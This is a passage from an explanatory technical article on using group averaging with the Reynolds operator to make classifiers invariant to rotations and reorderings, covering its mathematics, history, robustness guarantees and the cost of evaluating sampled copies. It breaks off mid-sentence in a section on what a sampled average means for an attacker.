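# Group-averaging with the Reynolds operator as a defence against transformation attacks

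## What is the Reynolds operator, and how does it make a classifier ignore a symmetry?

Group averaging makes a function return the same answer for an input and every transformed version of it. It transforms the input in every way that should not affect the answer, evaluates the function on each copy, and takes the mean. The Reynolds operator is the map that turns the original function into the averaged one. It grew out of nineteenth-century work on turbulent water and on polynomials. Machine-learning researchers now apply it to classifiers, partly for security, because an attacker who can only apply these transformations cannot change the averaged classifier's output.

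Here, a classifier is a function $f$ that takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score is the prediction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that the classifier gets it wrong, although a person would still label it the same way. Much of the research concerns changes to pixel values that are too small to notice. Rotating the picture can also fool a classifier that learned from upright photographs and does badly on sideways ones.

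### Groups, orbits and invariance

A group is a set of transformations that contains "do nothing", an inverse for each member, and every composition of two members. The quarter-turns of an image (0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees) form a group with four members. The turns by 0 and 90 degrees alone do not, because two 90-degree turns make a 180-degree turn, which is not in the set. The reorderings of a list of $n$ items form a group with $n!$ members, so a list of three items has six reorderings.

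A group *acts* on inputs when there is a rule that sends each member $g$ and input $x$ to a result $gx$, and applying $h$ and then $g$ gives the same result as applying the single member $gh$. For example, a quarter-turn acts on an image by moving its pixels, and a reordering acts on a list by moving its entries. The *orbit* of an input is everything the group can produce from it. Under quarter-turns, the orbit of most photographs has four pictures, though the orbit of a plain grey square has only one. Under reordering, the orbit of the list (1, 2, 2) consists of (1, 2, 2), (2, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 1).

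A function is invariant if its output stays the same when the input is transformed, $f(gx) = f(x)$. For example, the total of a list of prices is invariant under reordering. An insect's species is invariant under quarter-turns, an example from *Geometrically Constrained and Token-Based Probabilistic Spatial Transformers* (2025), so a good classifier should give every image in the orbit the same label.

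A function is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a matching, known way, so that $f(gx) = g f(x)$. A program that outlines the insect in the photograph should be equivariant, because the outline should turn with the picture. So should a program that rates each item in a list, because shuffling the items should shuffle their ratings in the same way.

### The averaging formula

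For a finite group $G$ with $|G|$ members, the Reynolds operator $R$ sends a function $f$ to the function

$$R f(x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} f(gx).$$

Suppose a base model is given a photograph of a cat in its four orientations and assigns "cat" the scores 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7, with the rest going to "dog". It classifies the second picture as "dog", and an attacker who finds this out will submit that one. The averaged model assigns "cat" the mean score, 0.7, and "dog" 0.3. These scores are the same for all four pictures, because rotating the input only changes the order in which the same four pictures enter the sum.

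The operator works on any function whose values one can add, and polynomials show best what it does. Take $f(x, y) = x^2 + 3y$ and the group with two members, "do nothing" and "swap $x$ and $y$". The swapped version of $f$ is $y^2 + 3x$, so

$$R f(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x^2 + 3y + y^2 + 3x\right) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + y^2) + \tfrac{3}{2}(x + y).$$

The original polynomial equals 10 at (1, 3) and 12 at (3, 1), while the averaged one equals 11 at both points. A polynomial that is already symmetric, such as $x + y$, stays unchanged. Averaging removes the part of a polynomial that depends on the order of the variables, which for $x - y$ is the whole polynomial, so the result is zero. Oliveira (2021) works through a three-variable example in *Lecture 16*, where averaging $x_1$ over all six reorderings of the variables gives $\tfrac{1}{3}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)$.

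The Reynolds operator averages a classifier's scores rather than its inputs, and this matters because averaging the inputs can erase the image. *A Bayesian Approach to Invariant Deep Neural Networks* (2021) writes the four quarter-turns as 4-by-4 matrices, which we can read as acting on a four-pixel image. Their mean is the matrix with ¼ in every entry, so applying it to the image replaces each pixel with the average brightness. Averaging a linear score loses the same information, because the result depends only on total brightness. Averaging a non-linear score can keep more. Call the pixels $a, b, c, d$, going clockwise, and let $f = ac$, the product of two opposite corners. Its average is $\tfrac{1}{2}(ac + bd)$, which is ½ for an image with two opposite corners lit and 0 for an image with two neighbouring corners lit, although both images are equally bright. Neural networks are non-linear,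 so averaging their scores need not discard everything except total brightness.

When the answer should turn with the input, one transforms the input, applies $f$, undoes the transformation on the output, and only then averages. Sannai, Kawano and Kumagai (2021), in *Equivariant and Invariant Reynolds Networks*, set the two versions side by side. The equivariant one is

$$\frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} g^{-1} f(gx).$$

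Some groups are infinite. Rotation by any angle is the obvious case, and there an integral takes the place of the sum:

$$R f(x) = \int_G f(gx)\, d\lambda(g).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the Haar measure, which spreads a total weight of 1 uniformly over the group, so that shifting a set of transformations by any member of the group leaves the set's weight unchanged. *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025) gives this definition for compact groups, which are, roughly, groups that don't extend to infinity. Rotations form a compact group because the angles come back round to zero. Translations along an endless line don't, and they have no such measure, because every one-metre stretch of the line would need the same weight and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1.

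Both formulas use $f$ only through its outputs, so one can average a model that somebody else has already trained. *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* and *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) both apply the operator to trained models without retraining them.

### Where the name comes from

In 1883 Osborne Reynolds, a professor of engineering in Manchester, showed by experiment that water runs straight through a pipe under some conditions and breaks into eddies under others. In *On the Dynamical Theory of Incompressible Viscous Fluids* (1895), he tried to derive that change from the equations of motion. He split the velocity at each point into a mean, taken over a small space around the point or over an interval of time, and a remainder. Launder (2015), in *First steps in modelling turbulence and its origins*, quotes the referee George Stokes calling the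 paper "very obscure", and blames much of its cool reception on Reynolds's wordy style.

Later mathematicians took a rule for averaging products from this work. Two velocity components can be written as $u = U + u'$ and $v = V + v'$, where the capitals are means and the primed parts average to zero. In the mean of $uv$, the cross terms $Uv'$ and $Vu'$ drop out, because $U$ and $V$ behave as constants inside the average and factor out. This leaves $UV$ plus the mean of $u'v'$, which engineers now call a Reynolds stress.

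This rule is usually only approximate for an average over a window that moves with the point. Reynolds knew this, and found only three kinds of mean flow, including rigid-body motion, for which the remainder averages exactly to zero. The rule is exact for an average over a group, because all members of an orbit receive the same value and averaging a second time changes nothing.

Zhang, Gao and Guo (2019), in *Reynolds algebras and their free objects from bracketed words and rooted trees*, credit the term "Reynolds operator" to J. Kampé de Fériet, who studied such operators as a mathematical subject in their own right. In his tradition the term covers any linear operator $P$ on functions that satisfies

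$$P\left(u\,Pv + v\,Pu - Pu\,Pv\right) = Pu\,Pv,$$

where $Pu$ is the function that $P$ makes out of $u$. That is broader than a group average. If $P$ also leaves its own output unchanged, as a group average does, the condition becomes equivalent to the simpler $P(u\,Pv) = Pu\,Pv$, the rule about pulling a mean out of a product. *An Algebraic Study of Averaging Operators* (2014) traces the link from operators of this kind to conditional expectation in probability theory, and that gives another way to read $R f(x)$: it is the score one should expect from $f$ on learning which orbit the input came from and nothing about which member of the orbit it was.

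### Hilbert's finiteness proof

The operator's first important use in invariant theory was in 1890, in Hilbert's *Ueber die Theorie der algebraischen Formen*. The paper concerns polynomials that do not change under a group of linear transformations of their variables. There are infinitely many of these invariants, and Hilbert settled whether there is always a finite list from which all the others can be built by adding and multiplying. For two variables and the swap, the list $x + y$ and $xy$ is enough. For example, the averaged polynomial above is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x+y)^2 - xy + \tfrac{3}{2}(x+y)$.

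The general argument rests on one property of $R$. If $h$ is invariant, then

$$R(hf) = h\,R(f).$$

This holds because $h(gx) = h(x)$ for every $g$, so $h$ is a common factor of all the terms in the sum. Weyl, in *David Hilbert and His Mathematical Work*, and Oliveira both give the following proof for a finite group.

1. Collect every polynomial of the form $a_1 b_1 + a_2 b_2 + \dots$, where each $a_i$ is an invariant without a constant term and the $b_i$ are any polynomials at all. Algebraists call this collection an ideal. Hilbert's basis theorem, which he proved for the purpose, guarantees that a finite number of invariants $a_1, \dots, a_t$ is enough to produce the whole of it. One can choose them homogeneous, meaning that all terms of a given $a_i$ have the same degree.
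2. Take any homogeneous invariant $p$ of degree $d > 0$. It belongs to the ideal, so $p = a_1 b_1 + \dots + a_t b_t$. The $b_i$ need not be invariant, and this is the whole difficulty. One may drop from each $b_i$ the terms of the wrong degree, which cancel anyway, and then every $b_i$ has degree below $d$.
3. Apply $R$ to both sides. The left side is already invariant and stays as it is. On the right, the property above pulls each $a_i$ out of the average, leaving $p = a_1 R(b_1) + \dots + a_t R(b_t)$. The coefficients are now invariants.
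4. Each $R(b_i)$ is an invariant of degree lower than $d$. If every invariant of lower degree is already a polynomial in $a_1, \dots, a_t$, then so is $p$. Constants start the induction, and a general invariant is a sum of homogeneous ones.

The basis theorem proves that a finite set of $a_i$ exists but gives no method for finding it. This offended Paul Gordan, then the leading figure in the subject, who according to Weyl exclaimed, "This is not mathematics, it is theology!"

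Weyl also points out that Hilbert never considered finite groups here. Hilbert's transformations were all the linear substitutions of determinant 1, an infinite group that is not compact and so has no uniform average. He instead used the Omega process, a differentiation procedure due to Arthur Cayley. Oliveira demonstrates it on the quadratic form $ax^2 + bxy + cy^2$, starting from the polynomial $ac$, which is not invariant. He transforms $ac$ by a 2-by-2 matrix with unknown entries $\alpha, \beta, \gamma, \delta$, then applies the operator $\partial_\alpha \partial_\delta - \partial_\beta \partial_\gamma$ repeatedly until the unknowns disappear. Two rounds leave $2(4ac - b^2)$, which is the discriminant up to a constant factor. The Omega process replaces the average in step 3. The term "Reynolds operator" therefore covers any operator that projects onto the invariants and respects multiplication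 by them. Averaging gives such an operator for compact groups, and other constructions give one for some other groups.

Averaging over continuous groups followed within a few years. Adolf Hurwitz generated invariants by integrating over groups of rotations in an 1897 paper, and *Lineage of the Theory of Invariant Integrals on Groups* (2022) begins its history with that work. Alfréd Haar proved in the early 1930s that every separable compact group has an invariant measure, and John von Neumann soon proved that it is unique, according to *A. Hurwitz and the origins of random matrix theory in mathematics* (2015). The multiplication rule also carried over, and *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022) states it for continuous functions on a space of data points, which are much closer to classifiers than Hilbert's polynomials were.

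### Two kinds of attack

In the security setting, an attacker has an input $x$ that the classifier labels correctly and wants to submit a changed version that it labels incorrectly. The defender knows a group $G$ of transformations that don't change the true label. Whether the defence works depends on which changes the attacker can make.

In a group attack, the adversary can only replace $x$ with $gx$, for any $g$ in $G$. This allows three alternatives to the original photograph if $G$ consists of quarter-turns, and more than 3.6 million alternatives to the original list if $G$ consists of reorderings of ten items. A perturbation outside the group is a change that no member of $G$ produces, such as adding faint noise to the pixels or replacing one item in the list with another.

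The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is a group attack. A quarter-turn is a group attack even though it alters nearly every pixel of a typical photograph, many of them drastically, while invisible noise is outside the group. The two kinds of change have also been studied separately. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes the work on small norm-bounded perturbations (changes whose total size stays under a fixed limit) as running parallel to the design of networks that are equivariant to rotations and similar transformations.

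The formula for $R$ handles the group attack directly, because the sum already includes all of $x$'s orbit, but it doesn't address noise. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025), which studies networks with built-in equivariance, concludes that they are less sensitive along the symmetry directions but remain vulnerable to adversarial changes perpendicular to them. The same paper also argues that symmetry reduces sensitivity off those directions, and the two claims are hard to reconcile as stated. In the averaged model, noise that lowers the correct score on only one of the four copies lowers the mean by a quarter as much, while noise that lowers it equally on all four lowers the mean by the full amount.

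## What does averaging guarantee against an attacker confined to the group?

An attacker who can only apply members of $G$ cannot change the averaged model's scores, even with full knowledge of the model. If all inputs in an orbit also share the same true label, the averaged model is exactly as accurate under a group attack as it is on unmodified inputs. That accuracy can still be lower than the base model's accuracy on unmodified inputs.

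### Why the scores cannot change

Suppose the attacker picks a member $h$ of the group and submits $hx$ in place of $x$. The averaged model computes

$$R f(hx) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f(g(hx)) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} f((gh)x) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{k \in G} f(kx) = R f(x).$$

The second equality is part of the definition of a group action, and the third renames $gh$ as $k$. As $g$ runs through the group, $k$ takes every value in the group exactly once, because the only $g$ that produces a given $k$ is $kh^{-1}$. The sum therefore has the same terms in a different order. For example, if the group consists of the quarter-turns and $h$ is the turn by 90 degrees, the angles 0, 90, 180 and 270 become 90, 180, 270 and 360, and a turn by 360 degrees is the same as no turn.

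The same argument works for a continuous compact group, with an integral replacing the sum and the shift-invariance of the Haar measure replacing the reordering of terms.

A function $f$ is invariant exactly when averaging leaves it unchanged. If $f$ is invariant, every term in the sum equals $f(x)$, so $Rf = f$. Conversely, if $Rf = f$, then $f$ is invariant because $Rf$ is. Since $Rf$ is always invariant, it also follows that $R(Rf) = Rf$. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) builds its theory on this equivalence between invariance and $Rf = f$.

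### Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy

If every input in an orbit has the same true label, the averaged model's robust accuracy against group attacks equals its clean accuracy. This holds on any test set and for any network, however it was trained. An input $x$ counts towards robust accuracy if the model labels $gx$ correctly for every $g$ the attacker could choose. The averaged model gives all of these inputs the same scores, so it labels them all correctly exactly when it labels $x$ correctly.

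The defence does not rely on secrecy or randomness, so an adaptive attack gains nothing. The attacker may have the weights, the code and unlimited time to search, but no member of the group changes the scores. This certificate covers every input, including those the model gets wrong. One pass over the unmodified test set therefore measures robust accuracy, though testing some transformed copies is still a sensible check for bugs.

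In practice, computers round when they add, so the last digits of a sum can depend on the order of its terms, and transforming the input changes that order. This could flip a prediction only if the top two classes were almost exactly tied. If the network is deterministic, sorting each class's scores before adding them removes the problem.

The equality does not make either number high. A classifier that predicts "cat" for every input is invariant, so its robust accuracy also equals its clean accuracy. But averaging never lowers the base model's robust accuracy under group attacks. The base model withstands a group attack on $x$ only if it is right on the whole orbit of $x$. Write $f_y$ for the score of the correct class and $f_c$ for the score of any other class. Then $f_y(gx) > f_c(gx)$ for every $g$, and averaging these inequalities gives $Rf_y(x) > Rf_c(x)$. The averaged model is therefore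 right at $x$ and, because it is invariant, on the whole orbit.

Training on transformed copies, the usual alternative, gives no such guarantee. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, trained networks on handwritten digits in all four orientations and measured how much the outputs varied when they turned a test image. As training went on, the variation became small on new digits but grew on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never seen. The networks had learned to ignore rotation for digits but not in general. Averaging over the four turns makes the variation zero on any image.

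### Two photographs at four angles

With two classes, the base model has a margin for one photograph at each of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. A positive margin means that the base model is right at that angle.

Suppose the base model's margins on a photograph are +2.0, +0.6, −0.5 and +0.3 at rotations of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. An attacker can fool it by turning the photograph upside down. The averaged model's margin is the mean, +0.6, at all four rotations, so it classifies the photograph correctly whichever one the attacker chooses.

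Now suppose the margins are +1.0, −0.8, −0.9 and +0.2. The base model is right on the upright photograph, but the mean is −0.125, so the averaged model is wrong at every angle, including upright. This error lowers clean accuracy on a test set of upright photographs but doesn't lower robust accuracy, because an attacker could already fool the base model with a quarter-turn.

With more than two classes, the averaged model's margin is at least the mean of the base model's margins, and it can be larger because the strongest wrong class may differ from copy to copy. Suppose the group consists of "do nothing" and a half-turn, and the scores for the correct class and two wrong classes are 2, 3 and 0 on the upright image, and 2, 0 and 3 on the turned one. The base model is wrong both times, with a margin of −1. The averaged scores are 2, 1.5 and 1.5, so the averaged model is right both times.

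### Averaging scores, averaging probabilities, or voting

Any rule that combines the outputs on the whole orbit and ignores their order gives an invariant classifier. One can average the raw scores, average the probabilities computed from them, or let each transformed copy vote for a class. All three give the same guarantee against group attacks, but they can assign different classes to the same input.

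The table below shows this for two classes. Here the margin $m$ is the difference in raw scores before the usual conversion to probabilities, so the probability of the correct class is $1/(1+e^{-m})$.

| Margins at the four angles | Mean margin | Mean probability of the correct class | Votes for and against the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0, +0.6, −0.5, +0.3 | +0.60 (right) | 0.62 (right) | 3 to 1 (right) |
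| +1.0, −0.8, −0.9, +0.2 | −0.125 (wrong) | 0.47 (wrong) | 2 to 2 (tie) |
| +4.0, −0.3, −0.3, −0.3 | +0.78 (right) | 0.56 (right) | 1 to 3 (wrong) |
| +6.0, −1.0, −1.0, −1.0 | +0.75 (right) | 0.45 (wrong) | 1 to 3 (wrong) |

A single very confident copy has the most influence when raw scores are averaged. Averaging probabilities limits that influence because no copy can contribute more than 1, while voting ignores confidence.

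Votes over a group with four members often tie, and a careless tie-break can destroy the guarantee. In the second row, if the tie were settled by trusting the copy that the user submitted, the upright photograph would get the right answer and the photograph turned by 90 degrees would get the wrong one, so the attack would work. A tie-break is safe if it depends only on things that are the same across the orbit, such as a fixed ranking of the classes or the averaged scores.

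The choice among these rules may matter little in practice. Medeiros (2026), in *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, compared averaged probabilities, majority votes and confidence-weighted votes on small medical images and found they performed about equally well. The transformations were random flips, small rotations, crops and colour changes, which don't form a group, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about full group averages.

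### Four conditions

The guarantee that robust accuracy equals clean accuracy depends on four conditions. Each fails in a different way.

1. The transformations act as a group on the input that the averaging code receives. Suppose a system cuts out the top-left corner of each photograph and then averages over quarter-turns of the corner. An attacker who turns the full photograph makes the system cut out a different part of the scene, and the averages no longer match. The averaging has to come before the crop. Rotations by angles such as 45 degrees meet this condition only approximately, because they need interpolation between pixels.

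2. The average includes every member of the group. Take the photograph with margins +2.0, +0.6, −0.5 and +0.3, and average only over the turns by 0 and 90 degrees. The upright photograph gets +1.3, but the upside-down one gets the mean of −0.5 and +0.3, which is −0.1. The attack works again, although the averaged model is right on the unmodified photograph.

3. The true label is constant on each orbit. If it isn't, the scores still cannot change, but the one answer that the model gives for the whole orbit must be wrong for part of it, as with a handwritten 6 and 9 under half-turns.

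4. The attacker can apply members of the group and nothing else. An attacker who adds noise is outside the guarantee, and so is one who tampers with the weights or chooses a photograph that the model already gets wrong.

Against an averaged model, combining a rotation with noise gives an attacker no advantage over noise alone. If the attacker rotates a photograph $x$ by $g$ and adds noise $\delta$, the result $gx + \delta$ equals $g(x + g^{-1}\delta)$, because rotating two images and adding them is the same as adding them and then rotating the sum. The averaged model therefore gives it the same scores as $x + g^{-1}\delta$, which is the original photograph plus noise of the same size, since rotating the noise doesn't change its size.

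None of the four conditions concerns how often each orientation occurs in the data, so the guarantee holds on a test set of upright photographs as well as on one with photographs at all angles. Whether averaging also improves predictions on ordinary inputs does depend on the data.

### What follows if the data are invariant too

A distribution of inputs is invariant if $X$ and $gX$ are equally likely for every $g$ in the group. Microscope images are roughly invariant under quarter-turns, since a slide has no natural top, but holiday photographs aren't, because people hold cameras upright.

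The cat photograph from earlier, with scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7 for "cat" in its four orientations, shows the difference. Let the correct score be 1 and measure the squared error. If all four orientations are equally common, the base model's mean error is

$$\frac{0.1^2 + 0.6^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.3^2}{4} = 0.125.$$

The averaged model always gives 0.7, so its error is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The improvement of 0.035 equals the variance of the four scores. But if the photograph always appears upright, the base model's error is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and averaging makes the error nine times as large.

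The general version of this calculation splits any function into two parts, $f = Rf + f^{\perp}$. Here $f^{\perp}$ is what averaging removes, and its own average is zero. If the data are invariant, the two parts are orthogonal, which means that the expected value of their product is zero. To see why, take any invariant function $s$. For each $g$,

$$\mathbb{E}[s(X) f^{\perp}(X)] = \mathbb{E}[s(gX) f^{\perp}(gX)] = \mathbb{E}[s(X) f^{\perp}(gX)].$$

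The first step uses the invariance of the data and the second uses the invariance of $s$. Averaging the right-hand side over all $g$ gives $\mathbb{E}[s(X)\,Rf^{\perp}(X)]$, which is zero because $Rf^{\perp}$ is zero. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[(f(X) - s(X))^2] = \mathbb{E}[(Rf(X) - s(X))^2] + \mathbb{E}[f^{\perp}(X)^2].$$

The last term doesn't depend on $s$, so the left side is smallest when $s = Rf$. The averaged model is therefore the invariant function closest to the base model in mean squared distance over the data. In other words, $R$ is the orthogonal projection onto the invariant functions.

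Elesedy and Zaidi use this to prove that averaging improves prediction. They suppose that each observed value is an invariant function of the input plus independent mean-zero noise. Averaging then reduces the expected squared error by exactly $\mathbb{E}[f^{\perp}(X)^2]$, which is greater than zero unless the base model was already invariant on essentially all of the data. The result holds for any model with finite mean square, including a neural network. Earlier theory had mostly produced upper bounds on the error of invariant models, and a lower upper bound doesn't prove a lower error.

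They also calculate the size of the gain when the base model is a linear regression with normally distributed, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. Let there be $d$ input variables, $n$ training examples with $n > d + 1$, and noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The expected gain from averaging is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{\dim A}{n - d - 1},$$

where $\dim A$ is the number of independent linear functions that average to zero. If the group consists of all reorderings of the variables, $\dim A = d - 1$, because the only linear functions that survive averaging are multiples of the total. If it consists of "do nothing" and a change of sign in one variable, $\dim A = 1$.

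With 10 variables and 111 examples, least squares has an expected excess error of $0.10\sigma^2$, and averaging over reorderings removes $0.09\sigma^2$ of it. Averaging over the sign change removes only $0.01\sigma^2$. With 1,011 examples, both reductions are ten times smaller, because a model with plenty of data learns most of the symmetry without averaging.

Elesedy extended the theory to kernel ridge regression, a non-linear relative of linear regression, in *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021). Two colleagues later found an error in that paper, which Elesedy acknowledges in the doctoral thesis *Symmetry and Generalisation in Machine Learning* (2023). The thesis treats the kernel case again and is the safer version to rely on.

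Squared error is not the only loss for which averaging helps. Suppose the loss $\ell$ is convex in the score, meaning that its graph never lies above the straight line between two of its points. Jensen's inequality then says that the loss of a mean is at most the mean of the losses:

$$\ell(Rf(x), y) \le \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \ell(f(gx), y).$$

This holds for each input separately and needs no assumption about the data. The right side is at most the largest loss on the orbit, so the averaged model's loss under the worst group attack never exceeds the base model's. For ordinary inputs, we must turn the right side into the base model's expected loss, which requires the data to be invariant. Under that assumption, Lyle and colleagues prove that averaging cannot raise the expected loss. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) gives squared error and cross-entropy,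 the usual training loss for classifiers, as examples of convex losses. It adds that an invariant model's loss has a floor if the true labels vary along orbits.

Both results compare a fixed model with its own average. They don't show that averaging during training gives a better model than training without it. When Lyle and colleagues trained a network on pictures of clothing with exact averaging over quarter-turns, the training loss went down but the network overfitted, meaning it fitted its training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

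In experiments on physical simulations, the benefit of averaging depended on whether the data was symmetric. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* applied the equivariant form of the average to networks that other researchers had trained to predict how fluids and chemical mixtures evolve. For a fluid full of self-propelled rods, averaging over the eight rotations and reflections of a square reduced the error one time step ahead from 0.063 to 0.035. Ten steps ahead, the error fell from 0.938 to 0.594. Always predicting the mean would give an error of 1. Averaging gave no improvement for a fluid whose layers slide past one another, where the equations are symmetric but the starting conditions in the data are not.

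### Why a lower loss need not mean a higher accuracy

Accuracy jumps when the margin crosses zero, so it isn't a convex function of the margin. Jensen's inequality therefore gives no guarantee about accuracy, and averaging can lower both the loss and the accuracy, even on invariant data.

In the second photograph above, averaging lowers both the loss and the accuracy. The margins are +1.0, −0.8, −0.9 and +0.2, and the cross-entropy loss at margin $m$ is $\ln(1 + e^{-m})$. The mean loss over the four angles falls from 0.83 for the base model to 0.76 for the averaged model, while the accuracy falls from one half to zero. Averaging turns the two bad mistakes into mild ones, which reduces the loss, but it also turns the two correct answers into mild mistakes.

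Averaging can do worse than this. With margins of +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 and −1.0, the base model is right at three angles out of four and the averaged model is wrong at all of them. Voting would classify this photograph correctly, by three votes to one, so it protects better against a single copy on which the model is confidently wrong. But voting gets photographs like the one with margins +4.0, −0.3, −0.3 and −0.3 wrong, while averaging gets them right.

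In real data such gains and losses largely cancel, so overall accuracy does not show them. In *Better Aggregation in Test-Time Augmentation* (2020), Shanmugam, Blalock and colleagues tested several networks, averaging each network's predictions over 30 flipped, cropped and rescaled copies of each photograph. Accuracy nearly always rose, but for ResNet-18, a small standard network, slightly more than a third of the labels that changed on ImageNet photographs ended up wrong. Many of these errors came from the crops, which make small objects more prominent, so that a palace was labelled a dome. Crops have no inverse, so they are not part of any group, and those particular errors would not arise with quarter-turns.

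*Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* counted the same kind of changes for a network that classifies jets, sprays of particles from a collision, by whether a quark or a gluon produced them. Averaging over four standardised views of each of the 200,000 test jets corrected about 2,026 answers and spoiled about 2,017. The net gain of nine jets is far smaller than the variation between trained networks, which was about 37. Averaging over 128 rotations about arbitrary axes corrected about 5,800 answers and spoiled about 10,900, lowering accuracy from 82.5% to 80.0%. These rotations don't match the data, because the detector records every jet relative to a fixed beam.

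The largest losses occurred on the medical images that Medeiros studied. Averaging over 50 random copies lowered accuracy in 11 of 12 network and data set combinations. ResNet-18's accuracy on images of bowel tissue fell from 87.0% to 55.4%. The networks had trained only on unmodified images, and the average left out the original. Medeiros mainly blames batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network using statistics stored during training that no longer fit the altered copies. The images were also only 28 pixels wide, so even a slight rotation or crop changed much of their content.

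These numbers are consistent with the theorems, because the copies included crops, blurring and colour changes that took the images away from the data distribution. They show what happens to clean accuracy when a base model handles most of the copies badly. A network trained only on upright photographs is in much the same position when it is averaged over quarter-turns.

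## How many transformed copies must be evaluated, and what do cheaper methods give up?

Group averaging runs the base model once for every member of the group. Quarter-turns require four runs, which is practical for most applications. But a list of 20 items has 20!, or about 2.4 × 10^18, orderings, and a computer that evaluated a million per second would need about 77,000 years for a single prediction. A three-dimensional object has infinitely many rotations, so nobody can run the model on all of them.

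Some methods reduce computation by giving up exact invariance, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Others keep exact invariance but work only for particular models, or make the output jump when the input changes slightly.

### The smallest exact average

How far can one cut the number of copies while treating the model as a black box? Tahmasebi and Weber (2025), in *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry*, study this through *averaging schemes*. A scheme gives each member $g$ of the group a fixed weight $\omega(g)$. The weights add up to 1, and many of them may be zero. The scheme turns $f$ into

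$$f_\omega(x) = \sum_{g \in G} \omega(g)\, f(gx).$$

The size of a scheme is its number of non-zero weights, which is the number of copies the model must process. The weights cannot depend on $x$. The *averaging complexity* of a set of functions is the size of the smallest scheme that makes every function in the set invariant. The Reynolds operator is the scheme with equal weights, so the averaging complexity is at most $|G|$.

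If the base model can be any function, no smaller scheme works. Take an input $p$ whose transformed copies are all different, and let $f$ equal 1 at $p$ and 0 everywhere else. At the input $g^{-1}p$, only the copy made by $g$ lands on $p$, so $f_\omega(g^{-1}p) = \omega(g)$. These inputs all lie in one orbit, so the weights must all be equal for $f_\omega$ to be invariant. Each weight is therefore $1/|G|$, so every copy must be evaluated.

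Real models are smoother than this spike, and fewer copies can be enough for a restricted set of functions. Tahmasebi and Weber prove that all $|G|$ copies are still necessary under two conditions. Every transformation in the group except "do nothing" must change at least one function in a basic set, and the model class must include products of up to $K$ basic functions. Their formula for a sufficient $K$ gives $d(d+1)/2 - 1$ for reorderings of $d$ numbers with linear functions as the basic set. For a 20-item list, all 20! copies are therefore necessary if the model class includes polynomials of degree up to 209.

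The proof uses Fourier analysis, illustrated here with quarter-turns. The values of a function on the four orientations of an image are a mixture of four patterns: $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, $(1, i, -1, -i)$, $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ and $(1, -i, -1, i)$. An averaging scheme multiplies each pattern by a number that depends only on the weights. The constant pattern is multiplied by 1, because the weights add up to 1. The other three numbers must be zero for the result to be invariant. These four equations for the four weights have only one solution, which is ¼ for each.

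If a pattern never occurs in the model, its equation can be dropped. For example, if a model's scores are already unaffected by a half-turn, only $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ and $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ occur, and averaging the copies at 0 and 90 degrees is exact. The theorem needs products because they bring back missing patterns. The square of $(1, i, -1, -i)$ is $(1, -1, 1, -1)$, and its cube is $(1, -i, -1, i)$. In a general group, matrix-valued functions called irreducible representations replace the patterns, and all of them occur once the class contains products of up to $K$ functions.

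### Approximate invariance from a random sample

Far fewer copies are enough if a small dependence on the transformation may remain. The function splits as $f = Rf + f^{\perp}$, where $f^{\perp}$ is the part that full averaging removes. Tahmasebi and Weber call a scheme approximately symmetric at level $\varepsilon$ if it cuts the mean square of $f^{\perp}$ to at most $\varepsilon$ times its original value. The mean is over the whole input distribution, which they assume is invariant. They prove that a single set of on the order of $\log|G|/\varepsilon$ copies achieves this for every function in the class.

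Their scheme is simply a random sample. If one draws $m$ members of the group uniformly and independently, the sample works with probability at least $1 - \delta$ when

$$m \ge \frac{8}{3} \cdot \frac{\ln|G| + \ln(1/\delta) + \ln 2}{\varepsilon}.$$

For 20 items, $\ln|G|$ is about 42.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, about 1,270 random orderings are enough, compared with 2.4 × 10^18 for the full average. The number needed depends on $\ln|G|$ because the same sample must work for every function. For a single function chosen beforehand, $m$ random copies leave on average $1/m$ of the mean square, however large the group is.

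Some groups need on the order of $\log|G|$ copies. For example, the group that changes the signs of any of $d$ numbers has $2^d$ members, and fewer than $d$ sign patterns cannot generate all of them by composition. Some function is therefore invariant under every sampled pattern but not under the whole group, and averaging over the sample leaves that function unchanged.

Tahmasebi and Weber tested the theory on this group with $d = 20$, which gives just over a million sign patterns. The target was a weighted sum of the absolute values of 20 random inputs. They trained a network without any symmetry, then averaged its outputs over random subsets of 1 to 1,024 patterns. Most of the reduction in test error came with the first 32 patterns.

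A sampled average can only be as good as the full average it approximates, and for very large groups the full average may be poor. Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, turned handwritten digits into sets of 100 points in the plane, listed in random order. A plain network trained on one random ordering per step and averaged over 25 random orderings at test time classified 22.6% of the digits correctly, compared with 25.5% for the same network without any averaging and 10% for guessing. There are 100! orderings, and the network had not learned to classify the digits in a typical one.

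### What a sample means for an attacker

An attacker cares about the worst case, and a mean-square guarantee says little about it. Suppose the defender averages over a fixed sample $S$. For an input $x$, let $e(h) = f_S(hx) - Rf(x)$ be the error when the attacker submits $hx$, and let $E$ be the root-mean-square of $e(h)$ over all $h$ in the group. No single square can exceed the sum of all the squares, so

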